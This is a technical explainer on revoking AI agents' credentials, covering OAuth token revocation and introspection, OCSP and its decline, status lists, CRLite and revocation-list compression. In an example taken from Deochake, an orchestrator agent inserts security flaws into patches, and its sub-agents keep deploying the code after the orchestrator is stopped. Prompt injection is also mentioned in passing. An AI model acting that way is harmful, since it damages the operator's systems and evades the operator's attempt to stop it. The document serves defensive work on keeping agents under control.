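# Revoking the credentials of AI agents, and the single points of failure that remain

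## What it means to revoke a software agent's credentials

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools and online services with little supervision. It may commit code to a repository, query a customer database or book a hotel room. Each service must identify the caller and check what it is allowed to do, so the agent presents a credential (a certificate, token or key). The issuer creates and signs credentials. The verifier is the service or gateway that receives a credential and decides whether to accept it. Revoking a credential or permission means withdrawing it before its stated expiry. An operator may need to do this because an attacker has taken over an agent, because the agent is doing damage without any attacker, or because its task has ended early.

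Revocation was a weak spot in internet security long before AI agents. Chuat, Abdou and colleagues reviewed the methods available for web certificates in *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) and found that most traditional ones suffer from delay, poor availability or loss of privacy. NIST, the US standards institute, still listed how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys among the open questions in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Most methods also rely on a central party, which can become a single point of failure, a component whose outage, compromise or misuse defeats the whole system.

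### What an agent presents

An X.509 certificate is a signed document that ties a public key to the name of its holder. A certificate authority (CA) issues it, and *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) defines the format for use on the internet. Two date fields, notBefore and notAfter, set the period in which the certificate can be used. According to *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an explainer from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, the standard provides a notAfter value that means "forever", though using it would be foolhardy. The time from issue to expiry is the credential's lifetime, or TTL (time to live). A certificate is not secret, so the agent proves that it is the holder by signing a message with the matching private key.

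OAuth is a framework that lets a user authorize an application to act on an account without sharing the password. An authorization server issues the application an access token, a string that represents the user's authorization. It often also issues a refresh token, which the application can exchange for new access tokens as old ones expire. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard on the subject, requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If a server cannot revoke access tokens, revoking the refresh token prevents renewal, but the current access token keeps working until it expires.

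An API key is simpler still. It is a fixed secret string that a service assigns to an account. In the NIST blog post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo note that such keys don't verify who is calling, usually give access to the whole service, and are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. API keys are also awkward to withdraw. In their review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) rate the revocation of static API keys as "manual, irregular" and that of OAuth tokens as dependent on the deployment. They conclude that no credential type is sufficient alone.

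### Why a valid signature is hard to withdraw

Certificates and many access tokens carry a digital signature. The issuer computes the signature from the credential's contents and a private key that it holds, and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the contents, and the check fails if even one character has been changed. The check takes very little time. Because the verifier needs only the issuer's public key, obtained in advance, it can run the check on its own machine even when the network to the issuer is down. A public key that a verifier accepts without further proof and uses to check all other keys is called a trust anchor.

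Withdrawing a credential is hard for the same reason. Its signature is evidence of what the issuer stated at the moment of signing, and nothing that happens later changes it. As Lane (2026) puts it in *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, summarising an essay by Michał Piszczek, a token can be cryptographically valid and operationally unauthorized. Revoking a token therefore means getting newer information to the verifier than the token carries. If none can arrive, the token can only be left to expire. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), which proposes a new token format, describes revoking a token that the receiver validates purely offline as extremely hard or even impossible.

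Lodderstedt and colleagues describe an alternative in which the token is only a handle, a reference to a record on the authorization server, with no usable content of its own. The service that receives the token must look it up on the server for each request. This makes revocation easy, because the server can change its record and refuse the next query. But every request now depends on the server being reachable. The choice between handles and self-contained tokens therefore largely determines the revocation method.

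### Stolen tokens and stale ones

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as a token that any party holding it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key, so a copy works as well as the original. When an agent carries bearer tokens across many tools and networks, the tokens can leak at many points.

The usual remedy is to bind the token to a key pair. Under the Internet Engineering Task Force standard *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, the authorization server ties the token to the client's public key, and the client proves with each request that it holds the private key. A thief who finds only the token in a log file therefore cannot use it. Lane notes that this protection fails when hostile code runs inside the client, because that code can sign with the client's private key. Binding also does not stop an agent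 that still holds its own token and key after its operator has stopped trusting it, which is the more common case below.

### Fifty sub-agents and a stopped orchestrator

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives an example of how much can go wrong even when no credentials are stolen. An autonomous coding assistant, the orchestrator, starts 50 sub-agents to patch a company's production code. Each sub-agent holds a one-hour OAuth token with write access to repositories, build pipelines and deployment targets. Midway through, the orchestrator starts generating patches that introduce security flaws. The operator notices and terminates it, but the sub-agents become what Deochake calls zombie agents and continue to push commits, trigger builds and deploy the bad code until their tokens expire.

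The operator in this story has confused two of four acts that everyday speech runs together.

*Stopping the process* ends one running program, but its authority may already have passed into remote tasks, other credentials, scheduled triggers or queues (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*). Asking a remote task to cancel is weaker still, since the common agent protocols treat cancellation as a request that the other side will try to honour. If a thief has copied the orchestrator's key, stopping the orchestrator does not prevent the thief from using it. Deochake treats control of the key as the decisive distinction. When an operator shuts down a misbehaving agent, the key stays with its rightful owner, but once an attacker has extracted it, no credential system can revoke it without some channel to the verifier.

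*Expiry* requires no action. Each token contains an expiry time, after which every verifier with a working clock refuses it. In the example, only expiry stops the sub-agents.

The operator wanted *revocation*, which means telling the authorization server that 50 particular tokens are no longer valid and getting the services that accept them to reject them. The OAuth standard describes invalidation as immediate but adds that, in practice, some servers may have received notice of it while others have not. Revoking only the orchestrator's token would leave the sub-agents' tokens valid unless the server's policy links them to it.

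*Rotation* replaces a key with a new one while the agent keeps its identity. It is routine maintenance and limits how long a thief can benefit from an undetected theft. Rotation alone does not disable the old key or the credentials made with it. Some services delete the old key in the same step, which makes replacing a key and disabling it look like one act.

A further step, de-provisioning, removes the agent's identity. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that an agent with revoked credentials may keep its registration and trust relationships, and so remain a dormant threat. South recommends purging the identity and all its entitlements everywhere. Surapani and colleagues prefer to move an agent through the states registered, active, suspended and retired, so that nobody mistakes revocation for deletion and destroys the audit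 record. The two positions are compatible if the operator removes the agent's entitlements but keeps the audit record.

### Why agents strain systems built for people

Identity systems for employees assume that access changes seldom, at the pace of hiring and leaving. Agents break this assumption in several ways, most obviously through their speed. In one of South's scenarios, a marketing analyst tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, and that one instruction leads to hundreds of calls within seconds. Piszczek estimates that a person whose access ends thirty seconds late may take two or three meaningful actions in that time, while an agent may make hundreds of tool calls. The number of actions that get through therefore matters as much as the length of the delay.

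Some tasks also run for days or weeks, such as South's example of an agent that enrols a new employee in several company systems. Tokens that depend on a user's login session do not suit such work, so the agent needs a durable identity of its own, which is more valuable to a thief. Long tasks therefore call for longer credential lifetimes, even though shorter ones are more secure.

Agents can also start other agents and pass authority to them, sometimes through token formats that let a holder make a narrower token without contacting the issuer. South calls revocation down such chains largely unsolved. The delegation graph, the record of who gave authority to whom, can grow while no human is watching, and one orchestrator may start hundreds of workers. There are also more reasons to revoke an agent's credentials, few of which have a counterpart when an employee leaves. Surapani and colleagues'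 list includes the end of a task, the removal of a tool, a change of prompt or model, abnormal call patterns, and detected prompt injection, where text from outside hijacks the agent's instructions.

Fisher and Galluzzo are less alarmed. They think these are mostly problems that identity management has had for decades, and that existing standards are the right foundation. They are probably right about the mechanisms, since a signed token is no weaker when an agent holds it. But the same delay in revocation does more harm when the holder works faster and has delegated its authority, so token lifetimes that were acceptable for people need to be justified again for agents.

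### Three routes to the verifier

In pull-based revocation, the verifier fetches status information, either for one credential or as a list covering many. In push-based revocation, the issuer or a party acting for it sends revocations to verifiers without being asked. A system can also rely on expiry, which requires no fresh status information because the issuer keeps lifetimes short and declines to renew the credentials it wants to revoke. The implementation note of the 2013 OAuth standard includes all three approaches, as a query on each use, a back-end exchange between servers (which had no standard at the time) and short-lived tokens with refresh.

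These methods can be compared by their exposure window, the time between the decision to revoke and the last moment at which any verifier still accepts the credential. If 49 services refuse a token and a fiftieth still accepts it, the window is still open. Under expiry alone, the window equals the credential's remaining lifetime. If the operator in the running example stops the orchestrator 20 minutes after the tokens are issued, the window is 40 minutes, and at worst it is the full hour. Under pull, it depends on how long verifiers reuse an old answer. Under push, it is the time a notice takes to reach the slowest verifier, with no upper limit if a notice is lost and nothing else stops that verifier from accepting the credential.

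"Short-lived" has meant anything from minutes to days. In 2019 Chuat and colleagues reported four days as the suggested validity of a short-lived web certificate. Deochake puts typical lifetimes at 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth access tokens and 5 to 15 minutes for short-lived certificates, and the suggested lifetime in the capability-token proposal is about five minutes. An agent working at machine speed could do a good deal of damage even in five minutes.

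Chuat and colleagues sort revocation schemes into four categories by who delivers the revocation information, and these categories recur throughout the literature. They study the web, where a browser checks a site's certificate. With agents, the service usually checks the caller instead.

| Category | On the web | Nearest equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Client-driven | The browser fetches a list or queries a responder | The service that receives the credential asks the issuer |
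| Server-driven | The site attaches a recent signed status to the connection | The agent presents recent proof that its authority still stands |
| Vendor-driven | The browser's maker sends revocations in software updates | A central party pushes revocations to services |
| Middlebox-driven | A network device delivers revocations for many machines | A gateway in front of the tools checks on their behalf |

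The equivalents are loose, but they help classify newer designs. Heartbeat credentials stop working unless a short signed message keeps arriving at fixed intervals. They belong with the server-driven schemes because the party being checked supplies the proof that they are still valid. The middlebox category includes RevCast, which broadcast revocations over FM radio.

### When the status is unknown

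Eventually a verifier will check a credential's revocation status and get no answer. It can then fail open, which means accepting the credential anyway, or fail closed, which means refusing it. Chuat and colleagues judge failing open to be effectively equivalent to not checking at all. An attacker who holds a revoked credential and can block the status query can use the credential as if it had never been revoked. Server-driven schemes have a similar weakness, because the attacker can leave the status out, so the verifier must know to expect one.

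Failing closed removes that opening, but it also stops agents whenever the status service is down. Deochake favours this approach for agents, denying access to any that cannot prove they are still authorized. A verifier then cannot distinguish a broken network from a deliberate revocation. An unnecessary halt delays an agent that patches code, but a sudden loss of access could be dangerous for one that manages a city's water distribution, another of South's scenarios. The operator of such an agent needs a safe fallback before choosing to fail closed.

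### Three ways a central party can fail

The party behind a revocation system may be unreachable even without an attack. Deochake lists control system outages, identity provider failures, query rate limits and delays between regions. Revoked agents then keep working if the system is set to fail open, and legitimate ones stop if it is set to fail closed.

The issuer may be *compromised*. Someone who steals its signing key can create new credentials that pass every signature check. If the same key signs status information, the thief can also mark revoked credentials as valid. Chuat and colleagues describe cases in which compromised certificate authorities issued illegitimate certificates for prominent domains, including Google's. Those cases led Google to develop Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look for certificates that should not exist. Many security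 arguments do not cover this case. Deochake's guarantees, for example, assume that no attacker controls the root authority.

Revocation may also be misused or mistaken. Even when the servers are running and the keys are safe, the order to revoke can be wrong because an administrator made an error, an insider meant harm or an automated detector raised a false alarm. The damage can be widespread, since revoking a large CA's certificate immediately invalidates every certificate it had signed, including those of blameless sites. Zhu and Wang describe a smaller case among agents, in which two independent parties have each authorized a shared worker. Deleting everything below the first party's grant also destroys work that the second still wants done.

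A defence against one of these failures can worsen another. Extra copies of an issuer's server help with outages, but if each copy holds the signing key, an attacker has more places to steal it from. Requiring two administrators to approve each revocation guards against error and malice, but it lengthens the exposure window when a justified revocation has to wait for the second administrator.

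## Asking the issuer about each credential

The most direct way to learn whether a credential is still valid is to ask its issuer each time the credential is used, which is the purest form of pull-based revocation. Web certificates have had a protocol for this since 1999 and OAuth tokens since 2015. The approach has largely failed on the public web, but some of the reasons do not apply to agents.

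### An OCSP query for a certificate

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a verifier check the status of one certificate instead of downloading a list of all the revoked ones. *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) specifies the exchange.

1. The verifier receives a certificate and reads in it the address of the issuer's OCSP responder, the server that handles status queries.
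2. The verifier sends the responder the certificate's serial number, a hash (a short fingerprint) of the issuer's name and a hash of the issuer's public key. The key is needed because two CAs may have chosen the same name.
3. The responder returns a status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". It adds the latest time at which it knew the status to be correct and, usually, the time by which newer information will be available. It signs the answer with the CA's key or with another key that the CA has certified for this purpose.
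4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the answer concerns the right certificate, and makes sure that the answer has not gone out of date.

"Good" means only that the responder has no record of revoking a current certificate with that serial number. The CA may never have issued such a certificate. "Unknown" usually means that the responder does not serve that issuer, so the verifier may try another source.

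A responder may also sign its answers in advance and hand out the same one until it expires. In *The Slow Death of OCSP*, Ristić (2025) surveyed several popular CAs and found that their answers were valid for about seven days. Industry rules at the time allowed anything from eight hours to ten days. If a CA signs a seven-day answer an hour before it revokes the certificate, the exposure window can last almost a week, because an attacker can save the "good" answer and replay it until it expires. The protocol lets a verifier prevent this by putting a one-time value in its query, which the responder copies into the signed answer. The responder must then sign a new answer for every query, and Ristić notes that few deployments support this mode. A seven-day answer would be useless for the one-hour tokens in Deochake's example, since it would outlast them.

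### Introspection and revocation of an OAuth token

The OAuth counterpart is token introspection, which Richer (2015) defines in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*. A service that receives a token sends it to the authorization server over an encrypted connection, along with the service's own credentials. The server must refuse callers it cannot identify, because an attacker could otherwise find a valid token by submitting guesses.

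The reply has one required field, "active", which is true or false. For an active token, the server may add the token's permissions, the application that holds it, the user who authorized it and its expiry time. One of Richer's examples describes a token with read and write permissions that lasts 6,000 seconds. If the token has expired, or the server has revoked it or never issued it, the reply should contain only "active: false", to reveal little about the server's records. A service with no right to look up that token receives the same reply.

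Introspection works for self-contained tokens as well as for handles. A service that can check a token's signature itself may still query the server to learn whether the token has been revoked.

The service may cache the reply, but not past the token's expiry. Richer sets no other limit and describes the choice as a trade-off. A long cache time reduces load on the server and the network, but a revoked token keeps working until the cached reply expires. Highly sensitive services can turn caching off. The service's operator therefore chooses roughly how long a revoked token can keep working, whereas with OCSP the CA largely decides how long an answer lasts.

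Introspection only reads the server's record. To change the record, the client (here, the agent's own software) sends a separate revocation request, which Lodderstedt and colleagues standardised. The client submits the token to be revoked and identifies itself, and the server checks that it issued the token to that client. The server reports success even if the token was already invalid, since the request's purpose has been achieved. If the server replies that it is unavailable, the client must assume that the token still exists and try again later.

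This procedure suits an application that cleans up after its user logs out. But an operator can't rely on a misbehaving agent to submit its own token for revocation, and so needs administrative access to the server's records. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that a user may withdraw the underlying grant and that a server may cancel tokens in response to a threat, but they leave the mechanism to each deployment.

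### Why browsers accepted certificates without an answer

As Santesson and colleagues describe it, a verifier suspends acceptance of a certificate until the responder replies, which amounts to failing closed. Browsers instead accepted the certificate if no reply came. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by a Chrome developer, explains that a browser often cannot reach the CA. Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, may require a guest to sign in on an encrypted page while blocking every other address, including the OCSP responder. The CA's server may also be down. A follow-up post, ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), adds that if browsers failed closed, an attacker who knocked out one OCSP service would take down many of the websites that depended on it, and that it was unclear whether CAs could afford to defend themselves.

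However, a check that fails open doesn't work when it is needed, and the 2012 post compares it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a revoked certificate to impersonate a website, an attacker must first intercept the victim's traffic. Someone who runs a fake Wi-Fi access point, or a government that controls the cables out of a country, can intercept all of it, and so can also block the OCSP query. The attacker can also forge a failure, because OCSP error messages aren't signed.

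The 2014 post argues that the check also fails against attackers who cannot interfere with the victim's queries, such as those who have hijacked a website's domain name. They can supply a saved "good" answer themselves, or use their control of the domain to get new certificates from one CA after another while the owner struggles to have each one revoked. Chrome turned off most of its OCSP checks in 2012.

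The same post makes an exception for signed software. An attacker can email a malicious program to a victim without intercepting any traffic, so having to block the status query makes the attack much harder. Agents' credentials are often closer to this case than to the browser's. A thief who has copied an agent's token can send it to a service from anywhere, but the service queries the authorization server over a connection that the thief usually does not control. Even a service that fails open will then refuse the stolen token as long as the server is reachable. This protection is lost during an outage, which an attacker may be able to cause by flooding the server with requests. Chuat and colleagues' conclusion that failing open amounts to not checking applies most fully where the attacker can block the query.

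The harm from failing closed depends on how often status servers break down. In 2018, Chung, Lok and colleagues queried 536 OCSP responders every hour for four months and found that 36.8% had at least one outage (*Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*). During those outages, verifiers that failed closed and held no cached answer would have rejected valid certificates. Santesson and colleagues suggest falling back on a downloaded revocation list when the responder does not reply.

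### Stapling, and why must-staple did not spread

With OCSP stapling, the website asks the CA for the status of its own certificate, so the visitor's browser doesn't have to. The website then attaches ("staples") the response to the opening messages of each connection. This saves the browser a network request and keeps the CA from learning who is visiting. The website cannot forge the status because the CA signs it, but an attacker with a revoked certificate can still leave it out.

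Must-staple was meant to close this gap. It is a marker the CA puts in a certificate at issuance that requires the browser to refuse any connection without a fresh stapled status. It depended on reliable responders, browsers that enforced the marker and web servers that stapled correctly, and Chung and colleagues tested all three. Of about 113 million valid certificates in April 2018, only 29,709 (0.02%) carried the marker.

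To test the browsers, the researchers obtained a must-staple certificate for their own website and switched stapling off. Only Firefox on desktop computers and Android refused to connect. Chrome, Safari, Edge and the others accepted the certificate without sending an OCSP query of their own.

The two web servers tested, Apache and Nginx, also had faults. Neither fetched a status before the first visitor arrived. Apache made that visitor wait, while Nginx sent the page without a status, which would lead Firefox to reject it. Apache also kept sending answers after they had expired, and when a responder failed, it discarded an answer that was still valid. A website owner who chose must-staple therefore risked downtime to protect only Firefox users.

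Chung and colleagues were still optimistic, because a handful of browser makers, CAs and server developers could have fixed most of these problems. Six years later, *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (Aas, 2024) reported that browser support was still poor and that popular servers still stapled in ways that risked serious downtime. Let's Encrypt, the nonprofit CA that had issued nearly all the must-staple certificates in the 2018 sample, stopped accepting requests for them on 7 May 2025. An organisation that controls both its agents and the services they call could introduce a must-staple rule more easily, because it could change both sides at once.

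### The end of OCSP at Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt's *Intent to End OCSP Service* traces the change to August 2023, when the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to make OCSP optional. Let's Encrypt shut down its responders on 6 August 2025. Aas, in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason. Each query told the CA which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep this information, but it could have done so by accident or been legally compelled to. Mozilla's *CRLite* adds that OCSP queries usually travel unencrypted, so anyone along the route can read them.

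The other reason was the resources that OCSP required. At its peak in 2025, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. More than 140,000 a second arrived at the content delivery network, a system of servers that keep copies of data close to users, and 15,000 a second reached Let's Encrypt's own servers. Aas writes that running OCSP had taken up considerable resources every year, even though the network company Akamai had donated the delivery service for ten years.

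OCSP also slowed browsing. Mozilla found that a query delayed the start of an encrypted connection by a median of 100 milliseconds. As Firefox moved 80% of its checks to CRLite, a compressed revocation list stored in the browser, the median time to set up a connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Other measurements of the delay vary widely. ImperialViolet reported a median of about 300 milliseconds in 2012, and Chung and colleagues cite a median of 20 milliseconds from 2016, when content delivery networks served most responses.

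Other CAs have followed. HARICA (2026) announced that its new public web certificates would contain no OCSP address by default from 2 March 2026. Google Trust Services postponed the same step to May 2026 because some customers needed more time to stop relying on OCSP (*OCSP Support Update*, 2025). Software outside the browser has been slower to check for revocation. The Ubuntu operating system added revocation checks to curl, a common tool for making web requests from scripts, only in release 26.10 (Pogorelec, *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next*, 2026).

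### Introspection inside one organisation

Much of what went wrong with OCSP matters less when one organisation runs the agents, the services and the authorization server. The organisation can already log what its agents do, so it learns little more from introspection. It can also decide for itself how much to spend on keeping the server available. Ristić thinks OCSP may survive in such private environments, where one party controls both ends and can require a real-time check.

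Revocation can then be fast. Suppose again that Deochake's 50 sub-agents have 40 minutes left on their tokens, and that the repositories, build pipelines and deployment targets all introspect tokens and cache the replies for 30 seconds. Once the server marks the 50 tokens as revoked, every service will refuse them within about half a minute. Without caching, each sub-agent's next call would fail.

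The load is manageable at this scale. If every sub-agent made two calls a second, introspection would produce 100 queries a second without caching and about five with 30-second caches at three services. A very large deployment would have more trouble than Let's Encrypt did, because it could not serve most replies from a content delivery network. An OCSP answer is the same for everyone and lasts for days, while an introspection reply is meant for one authenticated service and is useful only briefly.

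If each check with the issuer takes 100 milliseconds, a hundred consecutive calls take ten seconds longer. The delay hardly matters for an agent whose model spends several seconds choosing each step, but it would be noticeable in a scripted burst of calls.

### Introspection across organisations

The privacy problem returns when an agent uses other companies' services. Suppose an agent books a trip, and the airline, hotel and restaurant each query the issuer whenever the agent calls. The issuer then receives a timed record of the agent's dealings with all three. This can reveal more than OCSP did, because an authorization server sees which service is asking and whose token it holds, while a CA saw an internet address and a certificate. Without caching, the authorization server also sees every call, whereas a browser that had cached an OCSP answer did not need to query again for days. Richer's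 privacy advice deals mainly with what the reply reveals to the service, for example by suggesting a different user identifier for each one, and does little about what the query reveals to the issuer.

Each service also needs an account with every issuer whose tokens it accepts, since introspection requires the caller to identify itself. If an issuer's server goes down, its customers' agents lose access to services at many other companies, unless those services accept tokens they can't check or still have a cached reply.

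*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* argues that network access is now so widespread that the added delay, and the need to keep a validation service available, are acceptable in most cases. In its main scenario, a user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000 for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. The coordinator lets a flight agent reserve seats worth up to $1,500, but not pay for them. Once the user approves the plan, the coordinator revokes the reservation tokens and issues new ones that allow payment. The user can also revoke the coordinator's own token at any point as an emergency stop. Because every booking routinely involves revocation, tokens that nobody could revoke would be a serious handicap.

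The proposal includes no measurements, but part of the argument is convincing. An agent that books hotels over the internet needs a connection anyway, so it gains little from tokens that work offline. But that connection does not guarantee that the issuer's server is running. The validation service is also hard to reconcile with another of the proposal's aims, which is to prevent companies from linking their records about a user. The user has a separate identifier for each company, but a shared validation service would receive queries from both the hotel and the airline. Users could avoid this by running the service themselves, but they would then have to keep it online. The authors also sketch alternatives that don't require a central service. In one, the issuer publishes a single cryptographic value, and the service that receives the token uses this value to test a proof carried in the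 token. The authors consider the cryptography complex to manage.

A service can query the issuer for some calls and rely on a cached reply for others. Santesson and colleagues give large money transfers and stock trades as examples where up-to-date status is worth a query, and Richer recommends basing the cache time on how sensitive the service is. A hotel could use a cached reply when an agent searches for rooms and query the issuer only before taking payment. The issuer would then learn much less about the agent's activity, and a short outage at the issuer would delay payments but not stop searches.

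## Copying the list of revoked credentials to every verifier

A verifier can download a list of all revoked credentials in advance and look up each credential on its own machine, instead of asking about each one. The issuer then doesn't learn which credential the verifier is checking, and the check still works while the issuer is offline. It is hard to get a fresh copy to every verifier often enough, and much of the work on newer designs has gone into making the list smaller.

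### Certificate revocation lists

The oldest design is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file of the serial numbers of certificates a CA has revoked, sometimes with a date and a reason for each. The CA may drop expired certificates from the list. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (Korzhitskii, 2021) reports that industry rules required a new list at least every seven days. If a CA revokes a certificate just after publishing a list, verifiers may therefore keep accepting it for days.

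Plain CRLs are too big for browsers. Mozilla counted about 3,000 active lists in August 2025, totaling 300 MB, and a browser can keep its copy current only by regularly downloading them all again. CAs also pay for this traffic. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* cites an estimate that one CA's bandwidth bill rose by $400,000 a month in 2014, after the Heartbleed software flaw led to a wave of revocations.

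To save bandwidth, a CA can publish a full list occasionally and only the changes in between. Willemson (2018), in *Certificate Revocation Paradigms*, points out that verifiers will still all request each new full list at once, because their old copies expire at the same time. Issuing the new list well before the old one expires helps, because verifiers then request new lists at different times.

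An outage does less harm with a copied list than with OCSP. A verifier with yesterday's list still refuses every credential on it and misses only the newest revocations. An attacker who blocks the download can only keep new revocations from reaching the verifier. The verifier can also check the age of its copy, so its operator can set an age beyond which it fails closed.

### Status lists for tokens and verifiable credentials

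A CRL needs an entry of many bytes for each revoked certificate. A status list uses as little as one bit for each credential, whether revoked or not, because the credential contains the position of its bit.

There are two main specifications. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) covers signed tokens, such as OAuth access tokens. The IETF has approved the text, but in November 2026 it was still with the editors and not yet a published standard. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) covers verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a holder keeps and shows to others, such as a digital driving licence. W3C, the main standards body for the web, made it a Recommendation, the final stage of its standards process, on 15 May 2025.

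The token version works as follows.

1. When the issuer creates a token, it writes into it the web address of a list and an index, which is a position in that list.
2. The issuer keeps an array of bits, with 0 at that position for a valid token and 1 for a revoked one. With two bits per token, it can also mark a token as suspended.
3. The issuer compresses the array, signs it and publishes it.
4. The verifier checks the token's own signature and expiry time. It then fetches the list or takes a cached copy, checks the list's signature and reads the bit at the index.

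If any of these checks fails, the verifier should reject the token, so the default is to fail closed.

A list with one bit for each of one million tokens takes up 125 kB before compression. Since most tokens are never revoked, the list consists mainly of long runs of zeros, which compress well. Looker and colleagues calculate that it shrinks to about 14 kB if the issuer has revoked a random 1% of the tokens. Listing those revoked tokens by 128-bit identifiers would take about 160 kB. In the worst case, when half the tokens are revoked, compression saves nothing.

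Status lists also solve much of the privacy problem that introspection creates. In the earlier travel example, the airline and the hotel would both download the same file, and the issuer could not tell which token either was checking. Longley and colleagues require at least 131,072 entries in each list so that every credential is one of a large group. Because the issuer signs the list, another company can host it without showing the issuer who downloads it. A dishonest issuer could still track a token by giving that token its own list. Looker and colleagues note that a verifier handling many tokens could notice this from the number and size of the lists.

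If the issuer publishes a new list every P minutes and a verifier reuses its copy for T minutes after downloading it, a revoked token can keep working for almost P + T minutes. This happens when the issuer revokes the token just after publishing one list and the verifier downloads that list just before the next one appears. Looker and colleagues recommend counting T from the download because this spreads the load on the server. For critical uses, the verifier can check for a new list as soon as one is due, which cuts the exposure window to about P minutes.

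The issuer can also give the list an expiry time, after which no verifier may rely on it. This limits how long an attacker who blocks the download can keep a verifier using an old list. The sample list in the specification has a reuse time of 12 hours but expires 7,000 days after issue, so an issuer that copied those values would have little protection against such an attack.

A status list can revoke access as quickly as cached introspection if it is updated and downloaded often. Suppose the company in Deochake's example publishes a new list whenever it revokes a token, and its three services download the list every 30 seconds. The 50 sub-agents would lose access within about half a minute. The server would handle one download every ten seconds, compared with about five introspection queries a second, and adding agents or calls would not increase the number of downloads. Even with a 14 kB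 list covering a million tokens, each service would download only about 40 MB a day.

A service has to check the list of revoked credentials itself to be protected from a compromised wallet. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, the user's wallet checks a W3C status list before it signs a presentation of a credential. This keeps an honest wallet from presenting a revoked credential, but a compromised wallet could skip the check.

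### How CRLite covers every logged certificate

CRLite, a 2017 design that Mozilla has built into Firefox, compresses the existing revocation data for web certificates. These certificates have no index into a bit array, and adding one would require every CA to change how it issues them. CRLite gets the full set of certificates from Certificate Transparency, the public logs of issued certificates. According to Feisty Duck's *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking*, nobody could compile a complete set of CRLs for public certificates before these logs came into wide use in April 2018. Mozilla now also requires CAs to disclose their CRLs in a shared database.

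Schanck describes the process in the current version.

1. A Mozilla server reads the logs and records every unexpired certificate, identified by its issuer's key and its serial number.
2. The server downloads the disclosed CRLs to learn which of these certificates are revoked.
3. It builds a first-level filter that gives the answer "revoked" for every revoked certificate, but also for a small share of the valid ones.
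4. It runs all the valid certificates through this filter to find the false positives, and builds a second level that separates them from the revoked certificates.
5. The browser downloads both levels and checks each certificate locally, which takes about 10 microseconds for each downloaded file.

The first level consists of k columns of bits. A hash function selects rows for each certificate, and the browser adds up the bits in those rows, column by column, and records whether each sum is even (0) or odd (1). Mozilla's server treats the bits as unknowns and solves a system of linear equations so that every revoked certificate gives 0 in all k columns. A valid certificate is not part of the system, so it gives 0 in all of them only by chance, with a probability of about 1 in 2^k.

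If 8 million of 900 million certificates are revoked and k = 6, about one in 64 of the 892 million valid certificates, or 13.9 million, will look revoked at the first level. The second level is a single column in which the 8 million revoked certificates give 0 and the 13.9 million false positives give 1. A certificate is revoked only if all seven sums are 0. Mozilla has tested every certificate in the set, so the combined answer has no errors for those certificates.

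The filter's answer would be meaningless for a certificate outside the set, so the browser uses the certificate's signed timestamps from the logs to check whether the filter covers it. A log typically has up to 24 hours to publish a new entry, so Mozilla excludes certificates whose timestamps fall within that margin. The filter therefore usually doesn't cover a certificate during its first day.

### How small the file can be

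There is a limit to how far such a file can shrink. If r of N certificates are revoked, the file must identify the right set of r among all the possible ones. There are C(N, r) such sets (the number of ways to choose r items from N), while b bits can distinguish only 2^b cases. If every set is equally likely, the file therefore needs about log₂ C(N, r) bits on average. This is very close to N·H(r/N), where

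H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For 900 million certificates with 8 million revoked:

- p = 8/900 ≈ 0.00889
- H(p) ≈ 0.0606 + 0.0128 ≈ 0.0733
- N·H(p) ≈ 66 million bits, or about 8.25 MB

This comes to about 8 bits per revoked certificate. By Mozilla's figures, the CRLs of August 2025 took 300 MB to list 4 million revocations, or about 600 bits each.

The two-level filter comes close to the limit. Its first level needs about rk = 48 million bits, and its second level needs one bit for each of the 21.9 million certificates that reach it. The total is about 70 million bits (8.7 MB), plus about 2% because the equations need some slack.

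Yet Schanck reports a file of only 6.7 MB. The formula assumes that every set of r certificates is equally likely to be the revoked set, but some issuers revoke far more than others. Korzhitskii found that GoDaddy had revoked 34.5% of its certificates that expired in March 2020, while Let's Encrypt had revoked 0.35%, excluding one mass revocation.

Schanck's data structure, the clubcard, uses this by grouping the certificates by issuer and encoding each group separately. With nᵢ certificates in group i, of which rᵢ are revoked, the minimum becomes the sum of nᵢ·H(rᵢ/nᵢ), which is never larger than N·H(r/N). Suppose one issuer has revoked 1 million of its 700 million certificates and another has revoked 7 million of its 200 million. The first group needs 10.9 million bits and the second 43.8 million, about 6.8 MB in total, compared with 8.25 MB for the same totals encoded as one group.

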